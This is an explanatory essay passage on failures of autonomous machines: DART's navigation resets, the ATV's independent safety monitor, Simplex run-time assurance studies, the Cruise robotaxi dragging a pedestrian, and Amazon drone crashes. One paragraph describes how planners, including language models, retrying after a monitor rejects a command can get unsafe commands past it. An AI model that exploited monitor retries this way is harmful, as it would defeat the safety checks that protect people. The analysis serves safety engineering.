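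An error in speed is especially troublesome because it adds new error to every prediction. If the filter's speed estimate is wrong by 0.6 meters per second and the filter updates once a second, each prediction adds 0.6 meters of error, and each correction removes a fraction of the accumulated error equal to the gain. The error levels off at 0.6 × (1 − gain) / gain meters, which is 5.4 meters for a gain of 0.1 and 59 meters for a gain of 0.01. Real filters also correct the speed, but a low gain still lets a speed error affect the estimates for longer. NASA did not publish DART's gain values.

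On DART, the error kept coming back in a cycle:

1. The estimated and measured positions drifted too far apart, which triggered a reset.
2. The reset discarded the estimate and started a new one from the primary GPS receiver, including that receiver's speed reading.
3. The speed reading was wrong by about 0.6 meters per second.
4. The gain was too low to correct this in time, so the estimate drifted away from the measurements until the next reset.

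Each round took about three minutes. As a rough illustration, an error of 0.6 meters per second left uncorrected for that long adds up to 108 meters, or 17 times the radius of the waypoint. The receiver's error does not account for everything, since the calculated speed at impact was off by 1.8 meters per second, three times as much. Throughout, the thrusters kept firing in response to the bad data, which used up the fuel.

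A reset can help when a program has frozen, but it rarely helps when a program is running and producing wrong numbers. Prokop (2024), in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, reviewed 55 significant software failures, including DART's. In about 85 percent of them, the software produced wrong output, which rebooting mostly did not fix. In the rest, it produced no output. DART's resets made the problem worse because each one reintroduced the bad speed.

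### Eighty-three seconds

DART's collision-avoidance system depended on the same navigation data as its guidance system. This was a common-cause failure like the one in Yokohama, but the cause was inaccurate data instead of a broken wire. The designers had not anticipated errors this large.

The system eventually reacted. At 1.5 meters per second, a spacecraft covers about 125 meters in 83 seconds, so DART may still have had room to turn aside. NASA says wrong estimates of distance and speed kept DART from taking effective action, and does not mention a lack of time.

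The ground crew could see the excess fuel use and expected the mission to end early. They could not intervene because DART had no means of receiving commands, which its designers considered consistent with a demonstration of autonomy. The ability to send commands might not have saved the mission, since the crew did not know that a collision was coming. Still, the odd navigation data and unexplained fuel use would have been good reasons to call off the approach.

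DART meets all three conditions for a mission-persistence failure: it had a fault, it continued its approach, and breaking off the approach would have prevented the collision. Its software was faulty even if the GPS receiver was not really broken, because the software was required in writing to cope with speed readings up to 2 meters per second off, and it failed at 0.6. Uber's software at Tempe, by contrast, worked as designed.

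### How the errors got in

Croomes told reporters that "this almost worked", and that the accident would not have happened if any one of several errors had been avoided. Most of these errors had been left uncorrected because somebody thought they did not matter.

A change to the reset logic had made the software use the receiver's faulty speed reading, but most of the team thought the value was unused. The people who tested the receiver therefore saw no need to correct the known error, and the preflight simulations modeled its speed measurements as perfect. Export rules also made it hard for Orbital Sciences to talk freely with Surrey Satellite Technology, the British firm that supplied the receiver.

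Engineers introduced the wrong gain late in development, after fixing a missing unit conversion in a simulation model. The corrected simulations suggested that a lower gain would improve the close approach, so the engineers lowered it. Launch was near and they were under pressure to keep to the schedule, so they did not test the change on the flight hardware and software. The investigators later showed that the original gain would have ended the cycle of resets.

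The investigators traced these errors to a dozen root causes, including inexperience, poor software documentation and weak oversight. The design team had rejected experts' advice because the changes seemed risky. NASA's managers had ruled that examining raw test data was outside the scope of the agency's own oversight team. Much of the software came from the Pegasus rocket, which could follow a fixed sequence of timed commands, but a spacecraft approaching another one has to respond to unexpected events. NASA's safety office complained that the investigators' recommendations did too little to address the reuse of software like this.

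NASA headquarters disagreed with the investigators about one root cause, the contract. NASA had bought DART as a cheap, high-risk experiment, set broad requirements and left most of the detailed design to Orbital Sciences. For complex, high-priority missions, the investigators wanted to limit such contracts to initial concepts. Headquarters replied that the contracts were still suitable for flight experiments, given proper peer review and management. That is partly reasonable, because a good review could have caught the undersized waypoint under any contract. But Orbital Sciences' own reviews missed it, and NASA had left itself little control over the design. NASA also failed to tighten its oversight as DART grew from a cheap experiment into a high-profile part of its exploration program.

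In their failure analysis, engineers had worked out what would happen if a navigation component stopped working altogether, but not if it kept working badly. Prokop's figures suggest that complete failure is the rarer of the two.

### A spacecraft inside a spacecraft

The investigators recommended that future spacecraft of this kind have collision sensing completely independent of their main navigation sensors. Europe was already building something similar for the Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), a 20.7-tonne cargo ship that docked with the International Space Station by itself.

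The ATV's main computer consisted of three identical computers that checked one another. This protected the ship if one computer broke, but all three ran the same software, so a programming error could affect them all at once. ESA's *New state of the art software will safeguard ATV rendezvous* (2006) describes a separate unit that monitored the ship's position and the main computer's performance. If either went dangerously wrong, the unit would disconnect the main system and back the ship away from the station. Astronauts on the station and controllers in Toulouse could also trigger this maneuver.

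The unit had its own computers, software, batteries, trajectory sensors and thrusters. Its software had 15,000 lines, compared with about a million for the whole ship, because a small program is easier to test thoroughly. A company that had not written the software checked it.

Controllers later tried the avoidance maneuver in orbit, and ESA's project manager said the backup "works perfectly". The test showed that the backup could take over and fly the ship. It was weaker evidence that the backup would detect a real navigation fault, because that depends on which faults occur and what its sensors can pick up.

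An independent check can look redundant while the main system works. An earlier model of Amazon's delivery drone had physical landing switches, but Amazon dropped them from the drones that later mistook rain for the ground.

### The switching logic

The ATV's monitor is an example of **run-time assurance**. A complicated controller runs the machine, and a simple monitor hands control to a simple backup when the machine is about to become unsafe. The version that switches between two controllers is called the **Simplex architecture** and comes from work by the computer scientist Lui Sha. An aviation standard, ASTM F3269, sets out how to use run-time assurance in aircraft. Some monitors instead leave the main controller in charge and change a dangerous command just enough to make it safe. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes this approach for satellites.

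A Simplex system repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. The monitor uses sensor readings to work out the machine's current state, such as its position and speed.
2. The main controller proposes a command.
3. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
4. It checks whether the backup controller could still bring the machine to safety from there.
5. If so, the command goes through. If not, the backup takes over.
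6. The backup keeps control until the machine is well within safe limits, then hands it back.

The backup's **region of attraction** is the set of states from which it is certain to recover. The monitor only has to judge whether the machine will stay in this region, not whether the main controller is good. This makes the design useful for neural networks, which engineers cannot fully verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the design because testing before deployment cannot cover everything such a system will meet.

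Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a small example in which a neural network balances a pole upright on a motorized arm, with a backup controller ready to take over. A monitor reduces the state to a single number, xᵀPx, where x lists the angles of the arm and pole and how fast they are changing, and the matrix P weights them. The number is 0 when the pole stands still and upright, and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup is sure to recover. The backup takes over at 1 and returns control only below 0.1, so that the two controllers don't alternate rapidly at the boundary. After a strong push, the neural network began to lose control of the pole, and the backup brought it upright again.

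They left out step 3 to save computing time and checked only the current state. This is risky in principle, because one bad command could carry the pole past the point of recovery before the next check. It never happened in their tests, probably because they had drawn the region cautiously.

They also built a rover and had a neural network drive it down a corridor. Its monitor lowered the speed limit as the rover neared an obstacle and stopped it if the obstacle was very close. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor sent a stop command within 100 milliseconds. In another test, they simulated a cyberattack by doubling the network's speed commands. The monitor limited the speed where the rover got too close to the walls, and the rover finished the course.

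### What the monitor still shares

Safety monitors are rarely fully independent of the systems they monitor. The ATV's monitoring unit shared only propellant with the main system. DART's fault made it burn far too much propellant, and a similar fault on the ATV could have drained the supply the backup needed to escape.

Nesti and colleagues' two controllers shared much more. Both ran on a single chip, separated by special software. This separation protects the backup if the neural network's half crashes or is hacked, but if the chip or its power supply fails, both controllers stop. Two separate computers would avoid this but would add weight, take up more space and use more power. The rover's neural network and its monitor also used the same lidar readings. If the lidar showed a clear corridor where there was a wall, the network would keep driving the rover forward and the monitor would not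 intervene.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues (2026) draw a car's software as a diagram whose arrows show how information, and therefore faults, can pass from one function to another. They prove a rule that a monitor must not use the output of any learned function upstream of the function it checks. Otherwise, a single upstream fault can mislead both. The chance that the fault then makes the car unsafe is f₁ × f₃, where f₁ is the chance that the checked function's error spreads to the car's controls and f₃ is the chance that the fault spreads to the monitor. With a fully separate monitor, the chance is zero. DART's navigation data lay upstream of both its guidance and its collision avoidance.

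The proof assumes that the sensors never fail. This is a big assumption, because the car's driving software and its monitor both use lidar, so a lidar fault could affect both.

A cleverer monitor cannot make up for bad data. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider two situations that call for different decisions but look alike to the monitor. They prove that

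α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is the risk of approving something unsafe, β is the risk of refusing something safe, and δ measures how different the monitor's data are in the two situations, from 0 for identical to 1 for unmistakable. If the data are identical, a monitor that wrongly approves at most 1 percent of the time must wrongly refuse at least 99 percent of the time. For DART, the two situations were a satellite 130 meters away and a satellite about to hit it. If the navigation data looked the same in both, no program that relied on those data alone could have been both safe and useful.

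More sensors can make it possible to tell the situations apart. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) simulated a small vehicle with five sensors, two of which were falsified. Without the paper's safety filter, the remote controller calculated that the vehicle was on course while it was breaking its safety limit. The filter compared readings from all five sensors with the vehicle's expected motion and corrected the steering. This only works while enough sensors are right. DART carried two GPS receivers, but its resets relied on just one.

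The problem is fairly new to researchers who study deliberate attacks. According to *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), earlier work had not examined whether a monitor can evaluate its switching rule when an attacker corrupts its inputs.

A monitor with its own sensors and power can still share an assumption with the system it checks. DART's simulations and its navigation software both relied on the assumption that the speed reading was accurate, so the simulations could not expose the mistake. Prokop therefore recommends backups that differ from the main software in their requirements, tests and code.

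### Switching too late or too often

A wrong assumption about how a machine moves can also make a monitor react too late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a monitor for a delivery robot that had to stay within one meter of its path. The monitor predicted the robot's motion 0.05 seconds ahead, or one control step. This was always enough in 4,000 simulated runs with faulty steering, but the simulated robot moved exactly according to the monitor's equations.

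The real robot did not. The experimenters drove it in circles at about walking pace, injected faults and varied how far ahead the monitor looked. Added up over all their circular tests, the results were:

| Look-ahead (seconds) | Backup takeovers | Violations of the one-meter limit | Farthest from the path (meters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48 | 27 | 11.44 |
| 0.25 | 58 | 36 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 | 129 | 3 | 1.11 |
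| 0.75 | 70 | 0 | 0.68 |

With the shortest look-ahead, the backup often took over too late for the robot to recover safely. The equations left out things like wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. Looking further ahead solved the problem, but the experimenters found the right distance by trial and error, so the mathematical guarantee no longer covers the real robot.

A neural network that had learned from a human driver then steered the robot along an urban track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.42 meters of its path, and the backup took over about once per run, for roughly a second. The monitor took at most 4.13 of the 50 milliseconds available in each control step.

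Another weakness is that some planners, including language models, try again when a monitor rejects a command, which gives the monitor more chances to make a mistake. Wan and colleagues calculate that if a monitor wrongly approves 5 percent of unsafe commands, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 40 percent after ten attempts and 92 percent after 50. They propose that the monitor decide on the whole set of permitted commands first, so that retrying doesn't make an unsafe command more likely to get through.

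A monitor that switches early avoids many of these dangers but can make the machine nearly useless. Bansal and colleagues simulated a car whose driving software failed to detect an obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without a monitor and in none with a monitor. When the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger, the monitor braked so readily that the car finished only one run in ten.

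The researchers then let the monitor use the driving software's lane detector, which their rule allows because lane detection is not upstream of obstacle detection. The car finished seven runs in ten, still without a crash, but this monitor gives less protection if both detectors fail. As an illustration, if each fault had an even chance of spreading along any one arrow in the diagram, a car with both detectors faulty would become unsafe 75 percent of the time without a monitor, 50 percent with the strict monitor and 62.5 percent with the one that uses the lane detector.

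## Misread damage and the "minimal risk" maneuver: the Cruise robotaxi

The backups on the ATV and the rover could reach safety simply by backing away or stopping. But a car that has just crashed in city traffic can endanger people whether it stays in the road or moves out of it. On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and stopped, then set off again to get out of traffic. She was trapped underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet.

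The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Most of the public evidence comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned and released in a filing (Cruise, 2024). The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise had told regulators. Exponent worked from Cruise's own data and documents, and the public version of its report has many redactions.

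*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the two reports into one timeline. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible. That is sensible, although both reports are critical. Quinn Emanuel blames "poor leadership", and Exponent concludes that an attentive human driver would not have driven on after the impact.

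### From green light to final stop

The Cruise car, a converted Chevrolet Bolt with nobody on board, was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane. A human-driven Nissan was beside it on the left. After the light turned green, a pedestrian started across the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then paused in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. Times in the table start from when the Cruise car touched her. Koopman read the first two speeds off one of Exponent's graphs.

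| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software commands braking and steering | 19.1 |
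| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | – |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car sets off again, reaching up to 7.7 mph | – |
| 3.8 | Traction control reacts to abnormal wheel motion | – |
| 5.8 | The car enters a degraded mode | – |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good | 0 |

The Nissan's driver, who fled, caused the first collision. Whether the Cruise car could have avoided the second is disputed. Exponent thinks it might not have been able to, and that a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, since people take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. But Exponent also calculated that the car would have missed her if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before contact, which is when she landed in its lane. A car that waited for her to land would therefore have had to brake immediately, and the Cruise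 car braked about half a second after she landed.

If the car had reacted when the Nissan hit the pedestrian, it would have had another 2.1 seconds to respond. The Cruise software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that indicated a possible collision, but it checked only whether either would get in the car's way, not whether one might hit the other. Koopman adds that the car gained about 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds the pedestrian spent in its lane, because the software predicted that she would leave the lane in time. California law requires drivers to slow down when they approach someone in a crosswalk.

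### Why the software registered a side impact

The car detected that it had hit something. Its collision detection system chose a response based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. The right response to this crash was an emergency stop, after which the car would have stayed where it was. But the system classified the impact as a side collision, which called for a milder response, an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road.

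To locate the impact, the system used the object's last position from the tracking software. By then the pedestrian was lying so close to the bumper that the car hid most of her from its lidar. Only one raised leg was in view, bent toward the next lane. The system therefore placed her beside the car when she was in front of it. DART's collision-avoidance system also relied on position data that was already wrong.

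In the last two seconds before contact, the software repeatedly lost track of the pedestrian and detected her again. In Tempe, unstable labels of this kind prevented Uber's software from predicting a collision. They did not impair the Cruise car's response after the impact, because its collision system had a cautious default of treating anything that was not a vehicle or another large object as a person. Cruise apparently set no cautious default for the location of the impact, or the system would have assumed a frontal impact when the tracking was this poor.

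A map error also contributed. The car had stopped in the outermost lane, where the maneuver was supposed to take it. But its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and the car drove on to find another. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed put, and misclassifying the collision as a side impact would have caused no further harm.

The whole stop lasted about a twentieth of a second. No person could have intervened in that time, and the software gathered almost no new information about what was under the car. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact to the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

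### Stopped by a wrong diagnosis

The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, and after 3.8 seconds the traction control system reacted. The left rear wheel's rotation increasingly diverged from that of the other wheels. Two seconds later, the mismatch put the car into a degraded mode, which ended the maneuver. According to Luu's detailed notes on Quinn Emanuel's report, the car had flagged a failed wheel speed sensor. The sensor was working, and a wheel was spinning against the pedestrian's leg. According to Koopman, this was the left front wheel, whereas Exponent links the degraded mode to the left rear wheel.

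Cruise sorted malfunctions into five degraded states by how much driving ability the car had left:

| State | Condition | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless malfunction | Carries on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Finishes its current trip under stricter limits, then returns for repair |
| 3 | Malfunction that could impair driving | Pulls over to the side of the road and parks |
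| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually while steering away from places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

Exponent describes the response as an immediate stop, but the car took another three seconds to come to rest. Koopman argues that the response was a gradual slowdown, which matches state 4.

Without this intervention, the car could have gone much further. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's cars would travel up to 100 feet or one full block while looking for a place to pull over. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues it was good that this one had stopped after 20 feet.

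Comparing the wheels with one another was useful because it revealed a problem that the software had failed to recognize in the camera images. But none of the five states covered a person under the car. The car stopped because it wrongly diagnosed a failed wheel sensor, which its designers had classed as a serious fault. If they had put that fault in state 2, the car would have responded to the same evidence by finishing what it was doing.

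### A fault without broken parts

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. On the morning of October 2, the car had flagged its right front camera for recalibration, and technicians cleaned the sensors and ran calibration tests before returning it to service. It was not in a degraded state just before the crash. Koopman attributes the problem to functional insufficiencies, which ISO 21448 covers. The Tempe crash belongs in the same category.

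Two of the three conditions for a mission-persistence failure are easy to establish. The car moved again after it had stopped, and staying where it was would have prevented the dragging. The third condition, a fault, is harder to establish. The best candidate is the mislabeled lane edge in the map, which was a defect in data that the control system used, even if Exponent did not count it as a software fault. Exponent lists it among the causes of the restart. The car was also in an abnormal state by then, with a wheel running over and then spinning against a human body, whereas Uber's car in Tempe was in a normal state until the collision.

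On that reading the Cruise crash counts, but only just, since a definition that required a broken part would exclude it.

The car, which had no passenger, persisted in its own safety maneuver. It was already trying to get off the road, so an order to abandon the trip would have changed nothing. The maneuver that follows an abort needs its own stopping conditions. In this case, the only one that worked was meant to respond to a broken sensor.

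### What "minimal risk" promises

The robotaxi was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, a standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines this as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that the risk does not have to be minimal in any objective sense, and that J3016 excludes safety from its scope.

The definition also covers only the risk of a crash, not the danger to someone the car has already hit. The Cruise car arguably met it at its final stop, because it was stationary and out of the way of most traffic. But the car was standing on the pedestrian's leg, and firefighters had to use heavy rescue tools to free her.

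The definition is still useful, because J3016 is a vocabulary and engineers need a term for where a car with a failing battery should end up. But it is a mistake for a designer to treat the minimal risk condition as a goal that is always worth driving toward. Driving the last few yards to the curb usually makes everyone safer when the battery is failing, but after a collision it may be the most dangerous part of the trip.

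### Should a car move after a crash?

Cruise explained in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the maneuver was meant to minimize "safety risks and other disruption" after a collision, which in many cases meant pulling over out of traffic. Koopman thinks a car that has hit something should normally wait until someone has checked. The evidence for the premises behind these two positions is uneven.

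Stopping in a live lane can lead to further crashes. Other vehicles have hit cars that stopped this way, and the danger grows with the speed of the traffic. This reason for pulling over would be much stronger on a freeway than it was on 5th Street, where the limit was 25 mph and the Nissan had just come to rest in the next lane.

San Francisco had good reason to complain that stopped robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. Cruise's cars had repeatedly obstructed responders, and that August a line of stalled robotaxis had clogged streets in the North Beach neighborhood. Koopman suspects that this criticism pushed Cruise toward a design that cleared the road quickly. But the emergency crews who arrived about eight minutes after the October 2 crash used the car's communication link to ask Cruise to keep it where it was.

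The case for moving depends on the premise that the car can tell when it is safe to move, and that premise failed. The software had to judge the type, location and severity of the impact just after the collision, when the car's view was at its worst. Lidar on the roof or sides detects little of what is right against the bumper and nothing under the floor. Koopman adds that the aftermath of a crash varies so much that designers cannot foresee every case. After the crash, some Cruise staff called the sequence with the Nissan an "insane hypothetical".

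The premise can hold in simpler crashes. On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child who had run out from behind a parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* reports that the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact. The child stood up at once and walked to the sidewalk. The car then moved to the side of the road and waited there until the police let it go, and Waymo called 911.

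The same maneuver went wrong in San Francisco, but it seems to have been reasonable here because the child was visibly clear of the car. This case offers little evidence about whether the maneuver is reasonable when a victim is lying on the ground. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is examining how the car behaved before and after the impact.

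**A brief wait does little harm.** Koopman wants a car that has crashed to wait briefly for remote assistance, and not to move at all until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be under the car. He does not want to ban movement after a crash, and he agrees that clearing the lane quickly is desirable. In San Francisco, remote operators in Arizona had a live connection within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car had been moving again for about three seconds.

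Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. If a fleet has a collision of any kind every 100,000 miles, and each car waits ten seconds for an operator, the waiting cars would block a lane for a total of about 17 minutes per serious collision at the higher rate, and nearly three hours at the lower rate. Both delays are minor compared with a life-threatening injury, unless the stopped cars themselves lead to serious crashes.

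The higher rate also fits Cruise's record better. The company said it had driven a little over five million miles in total. If these events occur at random, the chance of at least one in five million miles is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 percent, at the higher rate and only 5 percent at the lower one. A single crash is not enough to establish the rate, but it gives no reason to prefer the lower one.

Koopman's argument works only if the person who checks gets it right, and the evidence on that is mixed. One remote operator later recalled seeing the pedestrian flung onto the hood and said that "you could see and hear the bumps". Another saw that the car was already pulling over. Yet Cruise's incident team first rated the crash as minor and took two hours to raise it to the highest level. According to notes from a meeting the next morning, the "minor collision" label came from the remote assistance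 staff, and a pullover was the designed response to a collision of that kind. An operator who followed this rule might have approved the maneuver.

Remote staff have made worse mistakes when they drive the cars themselves. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin, Texas. In July 2025, a remote operator took over a Tesla, sped up, and drove it over a curb into a metal fence. In January 2026, another operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Steering a car through a video link is harder than looking at a picture and answering one question, so these crashes are weak evidence against Koopman's proposal. But they suggest that operators need a clear view of the area around and under the car, and instructions to leave it where it is if they are in doubt.

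On a low-speed street, waiting seems better than moving, because a few seconds stopped in a lane rarely do much harm and a wrong decision to move can be catastrophic. The right choice is less clear on a fast road or when no operator answers. Koopman's other suggestion, a safety driver in the car, would address both situations, since a person on board could have looked under the car, but it would also remove much of the commercial reason for a driverless taxi.

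### The recall

On October 3, the day after the crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve the detection of pedestrians near or under a car. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided the data did not justify grounding the fleet. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event.

By that morning, more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging. In its first meetings with several regulators, Cruise did not mention the dragging. It tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection interrupted the playback. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had intended to deceive the regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and on October 24 it suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars. Cruise paused its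 whole driverless fleet two days later.

On November 2, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. It described the defect narrowly, saying that a car might pull over when it should stay still after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. An update to the collision detection system corrected this, and Cruise said that with the new software the car would have remained stationary on October 2. The notice does not describe an end to pullovers after crashes. Cruise seems to have still relied on the car to judge when to move, and to have tried to make that judgment more accurate.

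There is no good way to find out whether the fix worked. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the agency's investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had gone out of business and its software was no longer on public roads. NHTSA had analyzed 2,759 reports from Cruise, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of those conflicts ended in a collision, and three of the collisions involved an injury. That is too few to show whether a fix for such a rare event was working.

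A software recall may not stop the behavior either. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because they had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin recorded further violations after the update, according to Blad. These violations were common enough for cameras on the buses to show that the fix was inadequate. A defect that appears once in tens of millions of miles is too rare to be checked this way, so a manufacturer has to look for it in simulations and staged tests.

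### What the rules require

The global regulation on driverless vehicles, which a United Nations forum adopted on June 24, 2026, leaves most of this to the manufacturer. GlobalAutoRegs lists it as number 185. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as built around a safety case, a manufacturer's documented argument that its system poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the drafters relied more on this argument and on monitoring vehicles in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

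The rules specify when a vehicle must reach its risk condition, but not what route it takes or where it stops. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the accompanying guidance expects the vehicle to be fully stopped with the parking brake on. The drafters' change from "minimal" to "mitigated" risk condition partly addresses Koopman's complaint about the name, but it does not settle whether a car may move after hitting someone.

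A manufacturer could therefore still get approval for a pullover like Cruise's if its safety case persuaded the authorities, but it would have to meet a general standard. In the January 2026 draft, described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, that standard is a competent and careful human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same words. Exponent found that an attentive driver would have stopped to investigate, which suggests that the Cruise car would have failed that standard.

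The reporting rules are weaker. Manufacturers must continuously monitor their vehicles and report on how they perform (UN News, 2026). But in April 2026 SAE, the engineering society behind J3016, pointed out a gap in the text. According to GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers must report when a vehicle fails to reach its minimal risk condition, but not when it reaches that condition and stops in an unsafe place, or when conflicts occur on the way. The Cruise car did reach that condition, though a crash with a serious injury would presumably be reportable on other grounds. A near miss during a pullover might never be reported, even though near misses are the best warning that a maneuver is dangerous.

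In 2023, California's effective control over driverless cars was the permit. The DMV took Cruise's driverless cars off the road three weeks after the crash without having to show that the pullover broke a technical rule. This sanction is powerful, but it depends on the regulator learning what happened. At the federal level, NHTSA relied on crash reports and the recall. The United States has since supported the UN's work, and in January 2026 it announced that it would publish a companion set of global rules for public comment.

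The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022, since amended) offers a more specific model, which separates stopping from clearing the road. The vehicle first comes to a standstill. An operator on board may then ask it to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, and a remote operator may do the same if it is safe. The Cruise car reached about twice that speed, and nobody had asked it to move.

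These lines come from the regulation's definitions, which describe what an operator may do but don't by themselves forbid a car from moving unprompted. They still come close to what Koopman wants, because a person decides whether the car moves a second time. The speed limit also helps. At 6 km/h a car covers about five and a half feet per second, so an operator who hears a scream has some chance of stopping it within a car's length.

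## When stopping is the dangerous choice

In the European model, the vehicle comes to a standstill before anyone decides whether to move it. It is tempting to extend this to every automatic machine: if in doubt, stop. That advice depends on three premises:

1. The machine can tell when it is in doubt.
2. A stopped machine does little harm.
3. Other people and machines can avoid it.

All three assumptions hold often enough to make stopping a good default for slow machines on the ground. But accidents have shown that each can be false, and one of those accidents involved a vehicle that stopped exactly as designed.

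### Motors off at 217 feet

On the morning of December 16, 2024, Amazon was testing its MK30 delivery drone at a range in Pendleton, Oregon. One drone dropped a package at a dummy house, flew back to its asphalt pad and began to land. At 217 feet, it cut power to all six propellers. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 183 feet. Ignoring air resistance, a fall from 217 feet takes 3.7 seconds and ends at about 80 mph.

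Drones normally cut their motors as the last step of a landing. Faulty lidar readings led the software on Amazon's MK30 drones to register a touchdown, according to *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal. According to DroneDJ (2025), a recent update had made the lidar more sensitive and more easily confused by rain. The NTSB's probable cause is an improper altitude indication from the update, according to the copy RecallCheck published as *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*.

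Reports conflict on whether it rained. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, describes light rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The wrong altitude and the software update are not in dispute. But if something other than rain triggered the error, protecting the lidar against rain would not be enough.

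A rule beginning "if in doubt" would not have applied to the drones, because their software had a definite altitude, which was wrong. To detect doubt, the software would have needed a second source that could contradict the first. Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had one. Besides its lidar, it carried two squat switches, metal prongs that push in when the aircraft touches the ground, and it registered a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. In the air, both prongs would have been extended, so a false lidar reading alone would not have registered as a landing.

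If each sensor wrongly registers a landing with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least two do so is 3p² − 2p³. For p = 1 in 1,000, that is about three in a million. Independence is doubtful for the two switches, since the same mud could jam both.

Amazon has not explained why it removed the switches. One of Bloomberg's sources suggested that they mattered less once the company gave up on landing in customers' yards. The MK30 instead drops packages from about 13 feet. But it still has to land at its base, and its software has to detect when it has landed.

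Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. It also said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer than earlier models. The objection is partly fair, because the claim that the switches might have helped comes from three anonymous people, and an MK30 with switches could have had problems of its own. But rain cannot push in a switch's metal prong, so under the old voting rule the lidar alone could not have cut the motors. If Amazon's replacement for the switches was already in use that December, it failed twice in four minutes.

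Amazon paused deliveries in January 2025. It cited dust in Arizona, which could disturb an altitude sensor, and said the crashes were not the primary reason. It also wrote that it had never had an actual safety issue with that sensor. That is hard to reconcile with the two crashes unless Amazon meant only customer deliveries. On March 12, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a test plan that validated the software updates, including changes to altitude sensing, according to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*. Deliveries resumed within weeks. Amazon says the drone now combines several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading cannot cause an accident. It declined to describe the inputs, so outsiders can't tell whether they are independent, which DART's were not.

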